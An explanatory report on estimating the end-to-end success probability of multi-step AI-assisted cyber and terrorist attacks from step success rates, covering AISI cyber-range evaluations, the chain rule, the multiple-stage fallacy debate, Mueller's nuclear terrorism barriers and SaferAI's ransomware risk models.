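# From step success rates to the probability that a multi-step AI-assisted attack succeeds

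## Attack chains, step success rates and end-to-end success

An attack chain is the ordered set of steps that an attacker must complete to cause a particular harm. For example, a criminal who wants to hold a company's data to ransom has to get into its network, take control of the machines that matter and reach the data. End-to-end success means completing every step. AI developers and government institutes now test whether AI systems can carry out such steps, and many of their results are step success rates, which are the share of attempts at one step that succeed under stated test conditions. The danger to the company depends on the whole chain, so the step rates have to be combined into one probability. This requires a composition rule, and two reasonable rules can give very different probabilities from the same rates.

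Many of the measurements come from cybersecurity, where evaluators have built tests of single steps and simulations of complete attacks. The same arithmetic applies to any harm that takes several steps.

### Isolated tasks, prepared starts and full runs

In a test of an isolated task, the AI system gets one self-contained problem that isn't part of a larger attack. In cybersecurity, this is usually a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the solver has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave such challenges to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges. This rate depends heavily on which challenges are in the set. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack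 Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges. It solved 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones, 1 of the 12 hard ones and both of the remaining two. Its overall score of 11 out of 50 would have been quite different with another mix of difficulties.

A test from a prepared start is tied to a specific attack chain. The evaluator sets up the situation that would exist if the earlier steps had succeeded, and an agent (an AI model that can run commands and act on the results) continues from there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, in which evaluators divide the task into milestones and run the agent a few times from the start of each. An agent that always gets stuck at the second milestone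 is therefore still tested on the third.

In a full run, the agent begins at the first step and continues until it finishes or stops. Evaluators usually do this on a cyber range, a simulated computer network with security weaknesses. AISI's range "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the American government's AI testing centre, reports that the most capable models have since completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in 1 of 10. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, covers a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately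 planted route through it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both from OpenAI, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

Full runs come closest to measuring end-to-end success, but testing individual steps is still useful, partly because full runs are expensive. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for each solution by GPT-6 Astra. Someone also has to build the range first. The more important reason is that success can be rare. An agent with a 1% chance of completing a chain will fail all of ten full runs about 90% of the time, which makes it hard to distinguish from an agent with no chance at all. Step tests can distinguish the two, provided there is a sound way to combine the step results into an estimate of end-to-end success.

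### The chain rule

Write s1, s2 and so on up to sn for the events "the attacker passes step 1", "passes step 2" and so on. The probability of passing all of them is

P(all) = P(s1) · P(s2|s1) · … · P(sn|s1…sn−1)

The bar means "given". P(s2|s1) is a conditional probability: the chance of passing step 2, given that the attacker has passed step 1. This is the chain rule of probability, and it is always true. By definition P(s2|s1) equals P(s1 and s2) divided by P(s1), so multiplying it by P(s1) gives back P(s1 and s2). The next factor turns that into P(s1 and s2 and s3), and so on to the end. No assumption about the attacker, the target or the AI system enters anywhere. (If some step is impossible, the later conditional probabilities have no meaning, but the total is zero anyway.)

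People often multiply marginal probabilities instead. A marginal probability is the chance of passing a step regardless of what happened at the others, written P(s2) for the second step. Multiplying marginal probabilities gives the correct end-to-end probability if the steps are independent, meaning that success at the earlier steps doesn't change the chance of passing the next one. If the steps aren't independent, the product is correct only if errors at different steps happen to cancel.

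Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example that shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that one hidden fact about a campaign (all the attempts that one attacker makes at the same goal) determines whether every attempt at every step succeeds or every attempt fails. If the fact holds in half of all campaigns, each of two steps will have a success rate of 0.5 when measured across many fresh campaigns, and the product of the two rates will be 0.25. The true chance of passing both steps is 0.5, because an attacker who passes the first is certain to pass the second. The hidden fact is a common cause, which means one thing that affects success at several steps. A weak target or an able model would be a less extreme example.

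The probability an evaluator measures depends largely on the kind of test. A test that starts from a prepared situation is meant to estimate a conditional probability, and its accuracy depends on how closely that situation resembles the ones attackers reach by their own efforts. A score on isolated tasks is at best a marginal probability, and often it is not a success rate for any step in the chain. For example, the 73% that Claude Mythos Preview scored on expert challenges is not a success rate for any of the 32 steps of The Last Ones.

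In full runs, the conditional probability of passing a step is the share of runs reaching that step that passed it. Average progress is a different quantity. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, or 69%, but this is not a step success rate. A chain of 32 steps at 0.69 each would succeed about seven times in a million, whereas the model finished 3 runs in 10. The steps it didn't complete were mostly ones it never reached. Finishing all 32 steps in 3 runs out of 10 requires conditional probabilities with a geometric mean of about 0.96.

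UK AISI and CAISI define cyber ranges of this type as starting from initial network access, so even a full run leaves out the step of getting in. The best model's 7 out of 10 on The Last Ones is therefore the chance of finishing given that the attacker is already in the network. If getting in worked one time in five, and the rest then went as in the test, the chain rule would give the whole attack a success probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

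### How fast products shrink

If the steps of an attack are independent and all of them must succeed, the attack's probability of success is the product of the steps' success rates, which falls quickly as steps are added. An attacker with a 0.9 chance of success at each of ten steps has a 0.9^10, or about 0.35, chance of completing the attack, and so fails about two times in three.

| Rate at every step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 32 steps |
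|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.0008 |

A modest gain in a model's reliability at each step can make a long attack chain likely to succeed when success was previously very unlikely. With ten steps, raising every step's success rate from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the probability of end-to-end success from 0.35 to 0.60, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts that probability to 0.11. As a rule of thumb, a relative change of one per cent in every step's success rate changes the end-to-end probability by about n per cent in a chain of n steps.

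Chaining steps also magnifies measurement errors. Suppose an evaluator runs a step ten times, sees nine passes, and applies the rate of 0.9 to all ten steps of a chain. The 95% confidence interval for the step's true rate runs from about 0.56 to 0.997. Over ten steps, those limits give end-to-end success rates of 0.3% and 97.5%, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing about the chain.

The examples from here on use a chain of five abstract steps, A to E.

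| Step | Step success rate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.720 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.360 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.252 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.227 |

If the steps are independent and the attacker gets one try at each, the probability of end-to-end success is 0.227. Of 1,000 attempts, 900 get past step A, 360 get past step C, and 227 complete all five steps. The average of the five rates is 0.76, more than three times the end-to-end probability, so a report that gave only the average would be very misleading.

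More attempts end at step C than at any other step, and a fixed gain there also raises the end-to-end success probability most. Raising C from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies that probability by 1.2, to 0.272, while raising A from 0.9 to 1 brings it only to 0.252. If every estimated rate is five points too low, the true probability is 0.316, and if every one is five points too high, it is 0.158. Errors that most evaluators would accept at a single step therefore leave the end-to-end estimate uncertain by a factor of two.

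### From probability to risk

The probability that an attack succeeds is one part of a risk estimate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a standard form with four factors:

risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

With 40 attackers who each make five attempts a year, a success probability of 0.227 and $1 million of damage per successful attack, the expected harm is about $45 million a year. The number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes are separate factors because AI can affect them in different ways, drawing in more attackers and letting each one work faster. Doubling the number of attempts increases expected harm as much as doubling the probability of success, so an AI model that doesn't help anyone past a difficult step can still add substantial risk.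 Some published risk models estimate all four factors for particular kinds of attack, including the nine in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

The formula needs consistent units. Multiplying the probability by the number of attempts makes sense if the probability refers to a single attempt. A probability for a whole campaign already accounts for retries, so multiplying it by the number of attempts counts them twice.

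### Ways of listing the steps

An analyst has to list the steps of an attack before multiplying their success rates. Security analysts and risk engineers have several established ways to list them, which differ in how much they assume about the order of the steps and whether each one is necessary.

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the American defence company Lockheed Martin, set out the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The attacker has to complete all seven in order, and a defender who blocks any one of them stops that attempt. The probability that an attempt succeeds is therefore the product of the probabilities of completing each stage, given that the earlier ones succeeded.

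MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of what real attackers have done, kept by the American research organisation MITRE. It sorts behaviour into tactics, which MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines as the reasons for actions (such as "initial access"), and techniques, the specific methods. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the current version for company networks has 15 tactics and 227 techniques. To build an attack chain, an analyst must choose entries from the catalogue and put them in order.

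An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) distinguishes AND nodes, where the attacker needs every branch, from OR nodes, where any one branch is enough. A chain like A to E has only AND nodes, so it can't represent a second way of getting past C.

Event trees come from the engineering of hazardous systems such as nuclear plants. The analyst starts from an initiating event and traces the sequences of events that could follow. Each branch has a conditional probability, so by the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that whole sequence, given the initiating event.

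### What a composition rule has to settle

The figure of 0.227 is correct only if, among other things, steps A to E are all necessary and none is missing. Attackers do not always follow the listed steps. Zorz reports that on the Zero Energy range, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the external machines, a stage the designers had meant them to go through.

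The steps may also depend on one another. C's success rate may be higher than 0.5 among attackers who have already passed A and B, because those attackers may be more skilled and their targets weaker than average.

A composition rule also needs an assumption about what happens after a step fails. Simply multiplying the step success rates assumes that any failure ends the attack, but real attackers can usually try again. They may have to restart from the first step (a full reset), or they may need to retry only the failed step (saved progress). The chance of eventual success can be far higher with saved progress.

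Finally, an agent may notice and correct its own mistake, or a person may step in where the agent is stuck and then hand the work back. AISI's runs on Zero Energy had no human helper, and AISI expects that a person steering the agent could improve the results.

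## How the list of steps changes the answer

An analyst who lists the steps of an attack makes assumptions about what the attacker needs to do and which routes are available, usually before anyone has run a test. Two analysts who agree about everything the AI system can do may therefore reach very different probabilities because they divided the attack into different steps.

### Necessary steps, optional steps and alternative routes

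A step is necessary if no attack can succeed without it, and optional if attackers often take it but can succeed without it. An alternative route is another way to get past one or more steps. Catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK only partly help an analyst tell these apart, because attackers may use a technique in most attacks merely out of habit.

Treating an optional step as necessary makes the answer too low, because it counts some successful attacks as failures. Suppose that step B in the chain A to E, which has a success rate of 0.8, is optional and has no effect on the other steps. An attacker who fails at B carries on, so the true probability is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.284 rather than 0.227. Often, though, an optional step makes later ones easier. If C works half the time after a success at B and 30% of the time otherwise, the chance of passing C is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46, and the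 whole attack succeeds with probability 0.261.

Omitting a necessary step makes the answer too high, since the missing factor can't be greater than 1. If the attacker also has to complete a step F with a success rate of 0.6, the true probability is 0.136.

Overlooking an alternative route also makes the answer too low. Suppose a second way past C works 40% of the time, independently of the first, and the attacker can try both. The chance of getting past C is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and the end-to-end probability is 0.318. A route can also let the attacker skip several steps, as the misconfigured router on the Zero Energy range did. If one target in five has a flaw that takes the attacker straight from A to D, the attack succeeds with probability 0.295.

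| Mistake in the five-step list | True probability | Error in 0.227 |
|---|---|---|
| B is optional and affects no other step | 0.284 | too low |
| There is a second way past C | 0.318 | too low |
| One target in five has a shortcut from A to D | 0.295 | too low |
| A necessary step is missing | 0.136 | too high |

Mistakes in opposite directions can partly cancel out, which makes them harder to notice. An analyst who missed both step F and the second way past C would report 0.227, fairly close to the true value of 0.191. But the analyst would also expect a defence that completely blocked the known way past C to stop every attack, when about 11% would still succeed.

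### Dividing a step into smaller ones

Suppose an analyst splits step C into two steps of equal difficulty. Each has a conditional probability of about 0.707, because 0.707 × 0.707 ≈ 0.5, so the end-to-end probability doesn't change. As long as the conditional probabilities are right, splitting a step into any number of smaller ones doesn't affect the answer. Finer steps may even make the estimate more accurate, since a short, specific task is easier to test than a long, vague one.

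Dividing an attack into more steps can make the estimate too low if the person judging the probabilities avoids high numbers. Ten steps with a true conditional probability of 0.98 each give 0.82, but a cautious judge who puts each of them at 0.9 gets 0.35. With twenty steps, the figures are 0.67 and 0.12. The finer the division, the closer the correct probabilities are to 1, and the larger the error from avoiding high numbers. A judge may think 0.9 is a modest estimate for each step, but over twenty steps it implies an 88% chance that the attack will fail.

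The number of steps can also affect the answer when success rates are measured. An evaluator who sees a step pass all ten trials can't conclude that it always works. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one pass and one failure to the count, which gives 11/12, or 0.917. If an agent passes all ten trials at each of ten steps, multiplying the corrected rates gives only 0.42. The correction amounts to assuming, before any test, that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, with an average of 0.5. Dividing an attack into more steps therefore lowers the evaluator's starting estimate, from one in two for a single step to about one in a thousand for ten independent steps.

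A simple check is to ask a judge for the same probability at two levels of detail. If the judge gives each of five small steps a 0.9 chance of success, the implied probability that all five succeed is 0.59. If the judge gives 0.85 when asked directly about all five, at least one of the answers is wrong.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for a kind of argument that can make almost any event look improbable. Someone lists the stages that have to happen on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and ends up with a small number. According to Yudkowsky, the usual case involves three errors:

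1. People multiply unconditional probabilities when they need conditional ones.
2. They overlook alternative routes, so that some of the listed stages don't in fact have to happen.
3. They tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list drives the answer for anything towards zero. A motivated sceptic will also be tempted to list more stages.

A judge who knows the chain rule can still make the error with conditional probabilities. To estimate stage five, the judge has to imagine that stages one to four have all succeeded. If that would be a great surprise, it should change the judge's view of how the world works, but Yudkowsky argues that people revise their views much less for an imagined surprise than for a real one.

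Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which works out to 0.5^6, or 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Under Silver's numbers, the chance of passing the other two was 25%, while prediction markets put it at 74%. The market price was consistent with something like 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, and Yudkowsky points out that those estimates would have sounded overconfident without a market price to support them.

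The example is good evidence that Silver's probabilities for the later stages were too low, though perhaps weaker than it looks. Bettors knew the margins by which Trump had passed the first four stages and the rivals he had faced, not just that he had passed them. One nomination also can't show that the method usually fails, because events with a probability of 2% sometimes happen. The election forecaster Sam Wang discusses Silver's post-mortem in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016). Silver concluded that the forecast had no real statistical model behind it, and that a better starting estimate would have been 10 to 12%. That is about 0.7 for each of the six stages instead of 0.5, a difference that few people would have disputed at any single stage.

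Yudkowsky offers no data for the claim that people favour middling probabilities. The claim is plausible, but he doesn't establish how strong the tendency is or whether experts share it.

### Replies to Yudkowsky

Multiplying the conditional probabilities of the stages isn't a fallacy in itself, because it follows from the chain rule of probability. Anyone who objects to a particular estimate should be able to say which stage is unnecessary, which route is missing or which conditional probability is too low, and calling the whole method a fallacy makes it easy to avoid doing so.

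Jeff Kaufman made roughly this complaint in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a post on the blog jefftk, after Yudkowsky called Kaufman's estimate of the odds of success in cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) an "egregious" example. Kaufman replies that the estimates were always conditional, as a footnote to the original explained. For instance, the probability that the cryonics company would fail covered only cases in which society had not collapsed. Kaufman had also looked for alternative routes and found none likely enough to matter. Kaufman concedes more about middling probabilities, acknowledging that an early version had so many categories of "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure, an error Kaufman later corrected.

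Kaufman also accepts that it is hard to imagine a surprise properly. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gives an example from the cryonics estimate. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make nearly all of the later problems less likely. Most people can't adjust some thirty probabilities for every explanation of this kind.

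Kaufman cites the conversion funnel as evidence that the method works. Businesses use the funnel to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, and Kaufman says that multiplying the rates for each step does much better than guessing the overall rate. The discussion under Yudkowsky's post quotes a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time. The funnel is the better argument, but it supports a narrower claim, because a business can count how many of the people who reached each step went on to the next. Its rates are therefore measured conditional probabilities. An evaluator with many full runs can measure rates the same way, but an expert guessing at the eighth stage of something that has never happened has no such counts.

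Estimates of the risk of an AI takeover illustrate why those guesses tend to be wrong in the same direction. Joe Carlsmith's report multiplies the probabilities of six stages, and several reviewers gave their own probabilities for each. Of the 15 correlations between pairs of stages, 13 are positive, so reviewers who gave a high probability for one stage tended to give high probabilities for the others. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and the 15 correlations share data, but it fits the idea that each reviewer's probabilities come from one general outlook.

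If a reviewer's estimates for all the stages reflect a single outlook, seeing the early stages happen is evidence for the outlook that predicted them. For example, one reviewer might put all six stages at 0.9 and an equally credible one might put them all at 0.3. Averaging their estimates stage by stage gives 0.6 each time and a product of 0.047. But if one of the two is right, the overall probability is the average of their two products, which is 0.27. After five stages have happened, the optimistic reviewer is almost certainly right, and the probability of the sixth is about 0.9 rather than 0.6. The same reasoning applies to an attack chain in which a capable AI model helps at every step, because the model's ability affects the chance of success at each one.

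The opposite error occurs in arguments that an attacker could succeed by "any of these routes". If ten independent routes each have a true success probability of 0.01, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. A judge who is unwilling to go below 0.05 for any of them gets about 40%. Each added route raises the answer, so an analyst who wants to raise the alarm can keep adding them. If the routes share a step, such as escaping detection, they tend to fail together, and the formula overstates the danger even when the probability for each route is correct. People seldom write this calculation out. They usually just say that there are many ways for something to go wrong, which makes the error harder to spot than in a list of stages.

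### Mueller's twenty barriers

The best-known use of a long list of steps in security is the political scientist John Mueller's calculation about nuclear terrorism. *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010) lists 20 barriers between a terrorist group and a working bomb in the target country. If the group has a 50% chance of overcoming each barrier, which Mueller regards as heavily biased in its favour, its chance of overcoming all 20 is less than one in a million. If its chance at each barrier is one in three, which Mueller thinks somewhat more realistic, its overall chance is about one in 3.5 billion.

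Mueller was answering people who argued that a group could, with difficulty, get past each obstacle. The argument works against them, because a series of steps can be very unlikely to succeed even if none of them is impossible. The numbers are much less well supported. With a success rate of 0.8 for each barrier, the overall probability is about one in 87, and with 0.9 it is one in eight. Mueller gives no measurements that would favour one half over 0.8, yet choosing one half lowers the result by a factor of more than ten thousand.

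The 50% also stays the same from the first barrier to the last. A group that had passed fifteen barriers would have shown that it had unusual money, discipline and skill, so it would probably do better than an average group at the sixteenth. A later chapter for the Cato Institute says that the terrorists must overcome the hurdles "in sequence", but it also considers two other routes separately: getting a finished bomb from a government and stealing one. Mueller judges both less likely to work than building one.

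Matthew Bunn of Harvard University had already published a model with far fewer steps, *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006). It includes several alternative ways of acquiring the material, and the think tank BASIC gives their success probabilities as 0.3 for theft by an insider, 0.2 for theft by outsiders, 0.2 for the black market and 0.05 for persuading a state. Turning the material into a weapon has a probability of 0.4. All of these are lower than Mueller's one half. Yet the insider route has a 0.12 chance of producing a weapon, not counting delivery, which is more than 100,000 times Mueller's figure for the whole attack. Most of the gap comes from the number of steps. An expert may accept 0.4 for building a weapon and also accept 0.5 for each of ten tasks within it, without noticing that the ten tasks together would then have only about a one in a thousand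 chance of success.

Bunn's model puts the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack at 29% over a decade. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, show how little evidence supports the model's inputs. Bunn's estimates for the black market, for example, draw on two groups that tried to buy nuclear material there, Aum Shinrikyo and al Qaeda, and neither obtained any. Bunn acknowledges this limitation.

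Michael Levi, in *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), took the obstacles as seriously as Mueller does but did not multiply a fixed probability across a list of steps. Potter's review, *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, describes how Levi analysed the defence as one integrated system with many layers. Downes and Hobbs note that Levi also argued that defenders should prepare for a wide range of terrorist approaches rather than a single model of how a group builds its skills. In a debate that Jeffrey Lewis describes in *More Nuclear Terrorism*, Levi wrote of the overall probability of an attack, "I doubt anyone knows". Bunn and Levi published these works before Mueller's article, so they are rival approaches rather than replies to his calculation.

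Graham Allison replied to Mueller's scepticism in *A Response to the Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (Allison, 2009). He stressed the consequences, arguing that even a small chance of catastrophe demands action. But the size of that chance still matters. For an attack that would kill 100,000 people, a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt means 0.1 expected deaths per attempt, while a one-in-a-hundred chance means 1,000.

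Downes and Hobbs contrast Mueller's estimate of one in three billion with Allison's judgement that an attack is more likely than not. They treat both as annual probabilities, but Mueller's figure is per attempt, and Allison's, as Mueller quotes it in the Cato chapter, covers a decade. The two would still be far apart if converted to the same units. Downes and Hobbs conclude that numerical estimates in this field are misleading, and that models are more useful for finding out where experts disagree. This seems right for Mueller's list, whose value lies almost entirely in naming barriers that people can then study rather than in the final number.

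### Attackers who choose their route

Mueller's list has a single path, while the event tree in the US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism risk had up to hundreds of millions. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* sets out the findings of a US National Research Council committee that reviewed the assessment in 2008. Five of the tree's 17 stages were opportunities for the defenders to detect or stop the attack, and the other twelve were choices by the attacker, such as the target. Experts supplied a probability for every option, and the model drew the attacker's choices at random from those probabilities.

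The committee's main objection was that attackers don't choose at random. They compare their options, watch what the defenders do and adapt. In the assessment, even a discovery that completely changed the expected harm from one kind of attack would not have changed how often the simulated attackers chose it. The committee wrote that for problems this complex the probabilities of an adversary's choices should be "outputs of analysis, not required input parameters". An expert would have to work through the attacker's whole decision before supplying them as inputs, and the committee saw no evidence that anyone had done so.

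An estimate can be far too low if it assumes that attackers will keep choosing routes in the same proportions after a defence changes. Suppose that attackers have two routes, with success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.25, and that experts correctly observe that 90% of them take the better one. The average success probability is 0.295. A new defence then cuts the better route's probability to 0.05. With the experts' old percentages, the model predicts that the average will fall to 0.07. But attackers who notice the defence will switch to the other route and succeed with probability 0.25. In a similar case, metal detectors at airports reduced aircraft hijackings, but, as Downes and Hobbs recount, terrorist groups turned to other kinds of attack, including hostage-taking and assassination, which killed as many people.

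The committee recommended models in which attackers observe the defences and try to achieve as much as they can. It noted that this gives an estimate of the risk that errs on the high side. Real attackers may misjudge their odds or stick to methods they know, so their probability of success will often be somewhat lower than that of the best available route.

The committee also criticized the number of stages. It called five consecutive production stages a "somewhat artificial taxonomy" and advised merging stages wherever the calculation didn't need them to be separate. It acknowledged that the finer division might help investigators, who can match individual steps to signs of what a group is doing. In a complete event tree, extra stages needn't lower the total risk, because the model adds up all the paths, but they do make each path look extremely unlikely. A typical path in the assessment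 had a probability of around one in ten billion, given the choice of agent, largely because the tree distinguished so many variations.

The committee found a mathematical error in the stage that dealt with repeated attacks. If an attacker who has succeeded once has a 0.9 chance of getting away with each further attack, the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 attacks. The assessment's formula gave 1.25, and a corrected version that the committee received later gave 91.

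Fixed choice probabilities are a particular problem when estimating how much AI adds to a risk. Suppose that 95% of attackers use a route with a success probability of 0.3, the rest use one with a success probability of 0.1, and a new AI model raises the second figure to 0.6. If the same percentage of attackers use each route as before, the average success probability rises from 0.29 to about 0.32, and the model seems to make little difference. Once attackers learn of the change and all switch to the improved route, the average is 0.6.

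## Multiplying conditional probabilities and simulating the result

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has published the most developed attempt so far to estimate the probability of a whole AI-assisted attack from its individual steps. Its nine risk models, which Murray and colleagues described in December 2025, cover attackers ranging from an amateur who sends fraudulent invoices to a state agency that steals weapons designs. The seven in between cover data theft, the sale of stolen access, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks.

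All nine models work the same way. Each takes an AI system's benchmark results as input. Experts have estimated how likely an attacker with such a system is to succeed at each step, and the model multiplies these conditional probabilities. It then combines the product with the number of attackers, their attempts per year and the damage per success to give an expected yearly loss in dollars, with a range around it.

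### The attack without AI

Each model starts from a baseline, which is the risk if attackers get no useful help from AI. The team drops any step whose failure wouldn't stop the attack, so optional steps don't lower the answer. For ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, the remaining steps, all of them tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, have these baseline success rates:

| Step | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
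|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution (running the attacker's code) | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery (mapping the network) | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection of data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and control (contact with the attacker) | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration (sending data out) | 85% | 70–90% |
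| Impact (encrypting the data) | 80% | 60–90% |

The product of the most likely values for the steps is 6.4%. With ten criminal groups, 200 attacks a year each and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the expected loss is about $102 million a year. The victim's decision to pay the ransom, which has a probability of 30%, isn't one of the steps, because the victim has to pay for its recovery either way. The decision affects only the size of the ransom in the damage estimate.

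The team compared these figures with what criminals are known to earn. Each ten-person group would take about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people the team believes are in this business earned at the same rate, the total would be about $600 million. The analysis company Chainalysis put ransom payments worldwide at $813 million in 2024. The agreement is reassuring, but it tests only the product of the factors, so half the success probability with twice as many attempts would fit equally well.

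To test the review process, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model and gave it to an expert, warning that some values might be wrong. The expert objected to all three but corrected them cautiously. Shown 85% for execution instead of the original 50%, the expert called it "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. This may be a sign of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, although a test with one reviewer can't establish that.

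### From a benchmark score to an AI's ability

The models use two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. For both benchmarks, the input to the models is the hardest task that the AI can solve reliably, and experts are told to assume that it can also solve every easier task.

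Real systems can fail easier tasks while solving harder ones. The best BountyBench result the team had was for an OpenAI coding agent that solved five detection tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. The team added these ranks to get 113, then looked for the longest run of easiest tasks whose ranks add up to no more than that, which was the first 14, with a sum of 105. The model therefore treats the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and none of the harder ones, although it had solved only two of the 14 and three that were much harder. An expert who sees this profile may overestimate the agent's reliability and underestimate the best it can do.

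Murray and colleagues report results for two levels of AI ability. The "state of the art" level is AI as of October 2025, and the "saturated" level is an AI that can reliably do all the benchmark tasks the models use. AI has improved so much since then that the saturated level is probably the better guide to current systems.

### Asking experts about one step

The team first tried its method on a single step in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). They asked how likely a criminal group is to develop and deploy working malware once it has deceived someone at a large company. Professional forecasters had put the probability without AI at 25%. Experts then saw five Cybench tasks, which the fastest human teams had solved in between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated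 the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its AI could solve. They spent seven and a half minutes on a first estimate and five discussing it, then had two and a half to revise it.

The estimates were 30–35% with the AI models of that time and 40–65% with an AI that could solve the hardest tasks. Seven experts completed the exercise, and the team excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question.

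Most of the spread came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. For the fourth task, the final estimates were 55% to 60% in one group and 33% in the other. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from an AI that could solve such problems. The second group thought that challenges of this kind are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems at once. Discussion narrowed the differences within each group but did not settle which group was right. The higher estimates are about 1.8 times the lower ones for a single step, but if the same disagreement occurred at three steps, the products of the three estimates would differ by a factor of nearly six.

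The experts also asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once. A success rate means little until these conditions are fixed. The later models describe the attacker and the target in much more detail, and define a task as solved if the AI gets it right more than nine times out of ten.

For the ransomware model, SaferAI ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For every factor and level of ability, each expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. With ten factors and five levels, each expert gave 50 sets of answers in each of the two rounds. To save work, the team didn't ask about any step with a baseline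 of 85% or more. In the table above, this leaves discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration at their baseline values. Even perfect success at all four would multiply the end-to-end probability by only about 1.7, so the omission limits how much uplift (the increase over the baseline) the model can show, but not drastically.

### What the estimates are conditional on

The team represents each attack as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which every node is an uncertain quantity and the arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents. The probability of any full set of outcomes is

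P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) · … · P(xn | parents of xn)

If every earlier step is a parent of every later one, the product of the conditional probabilities is the chain rule. Fewer arrows mean fewer probabilities to estimate, but each missing arrow is an assumption that the two quantities have no direct connection once the parents are known.

In SaferAI's networks, each step has two parents, the benchmark result and the previous step. Experts therefore estimate P(si | si−1, B), where B is the AI's ability, while the chain rule uses the probability given all earlier steps. Murray and colleagues argue that the two are equivalent for this purpose because every step is necessary. If any step fails, the attack fails, so P(s | not si) = 0 for every step.

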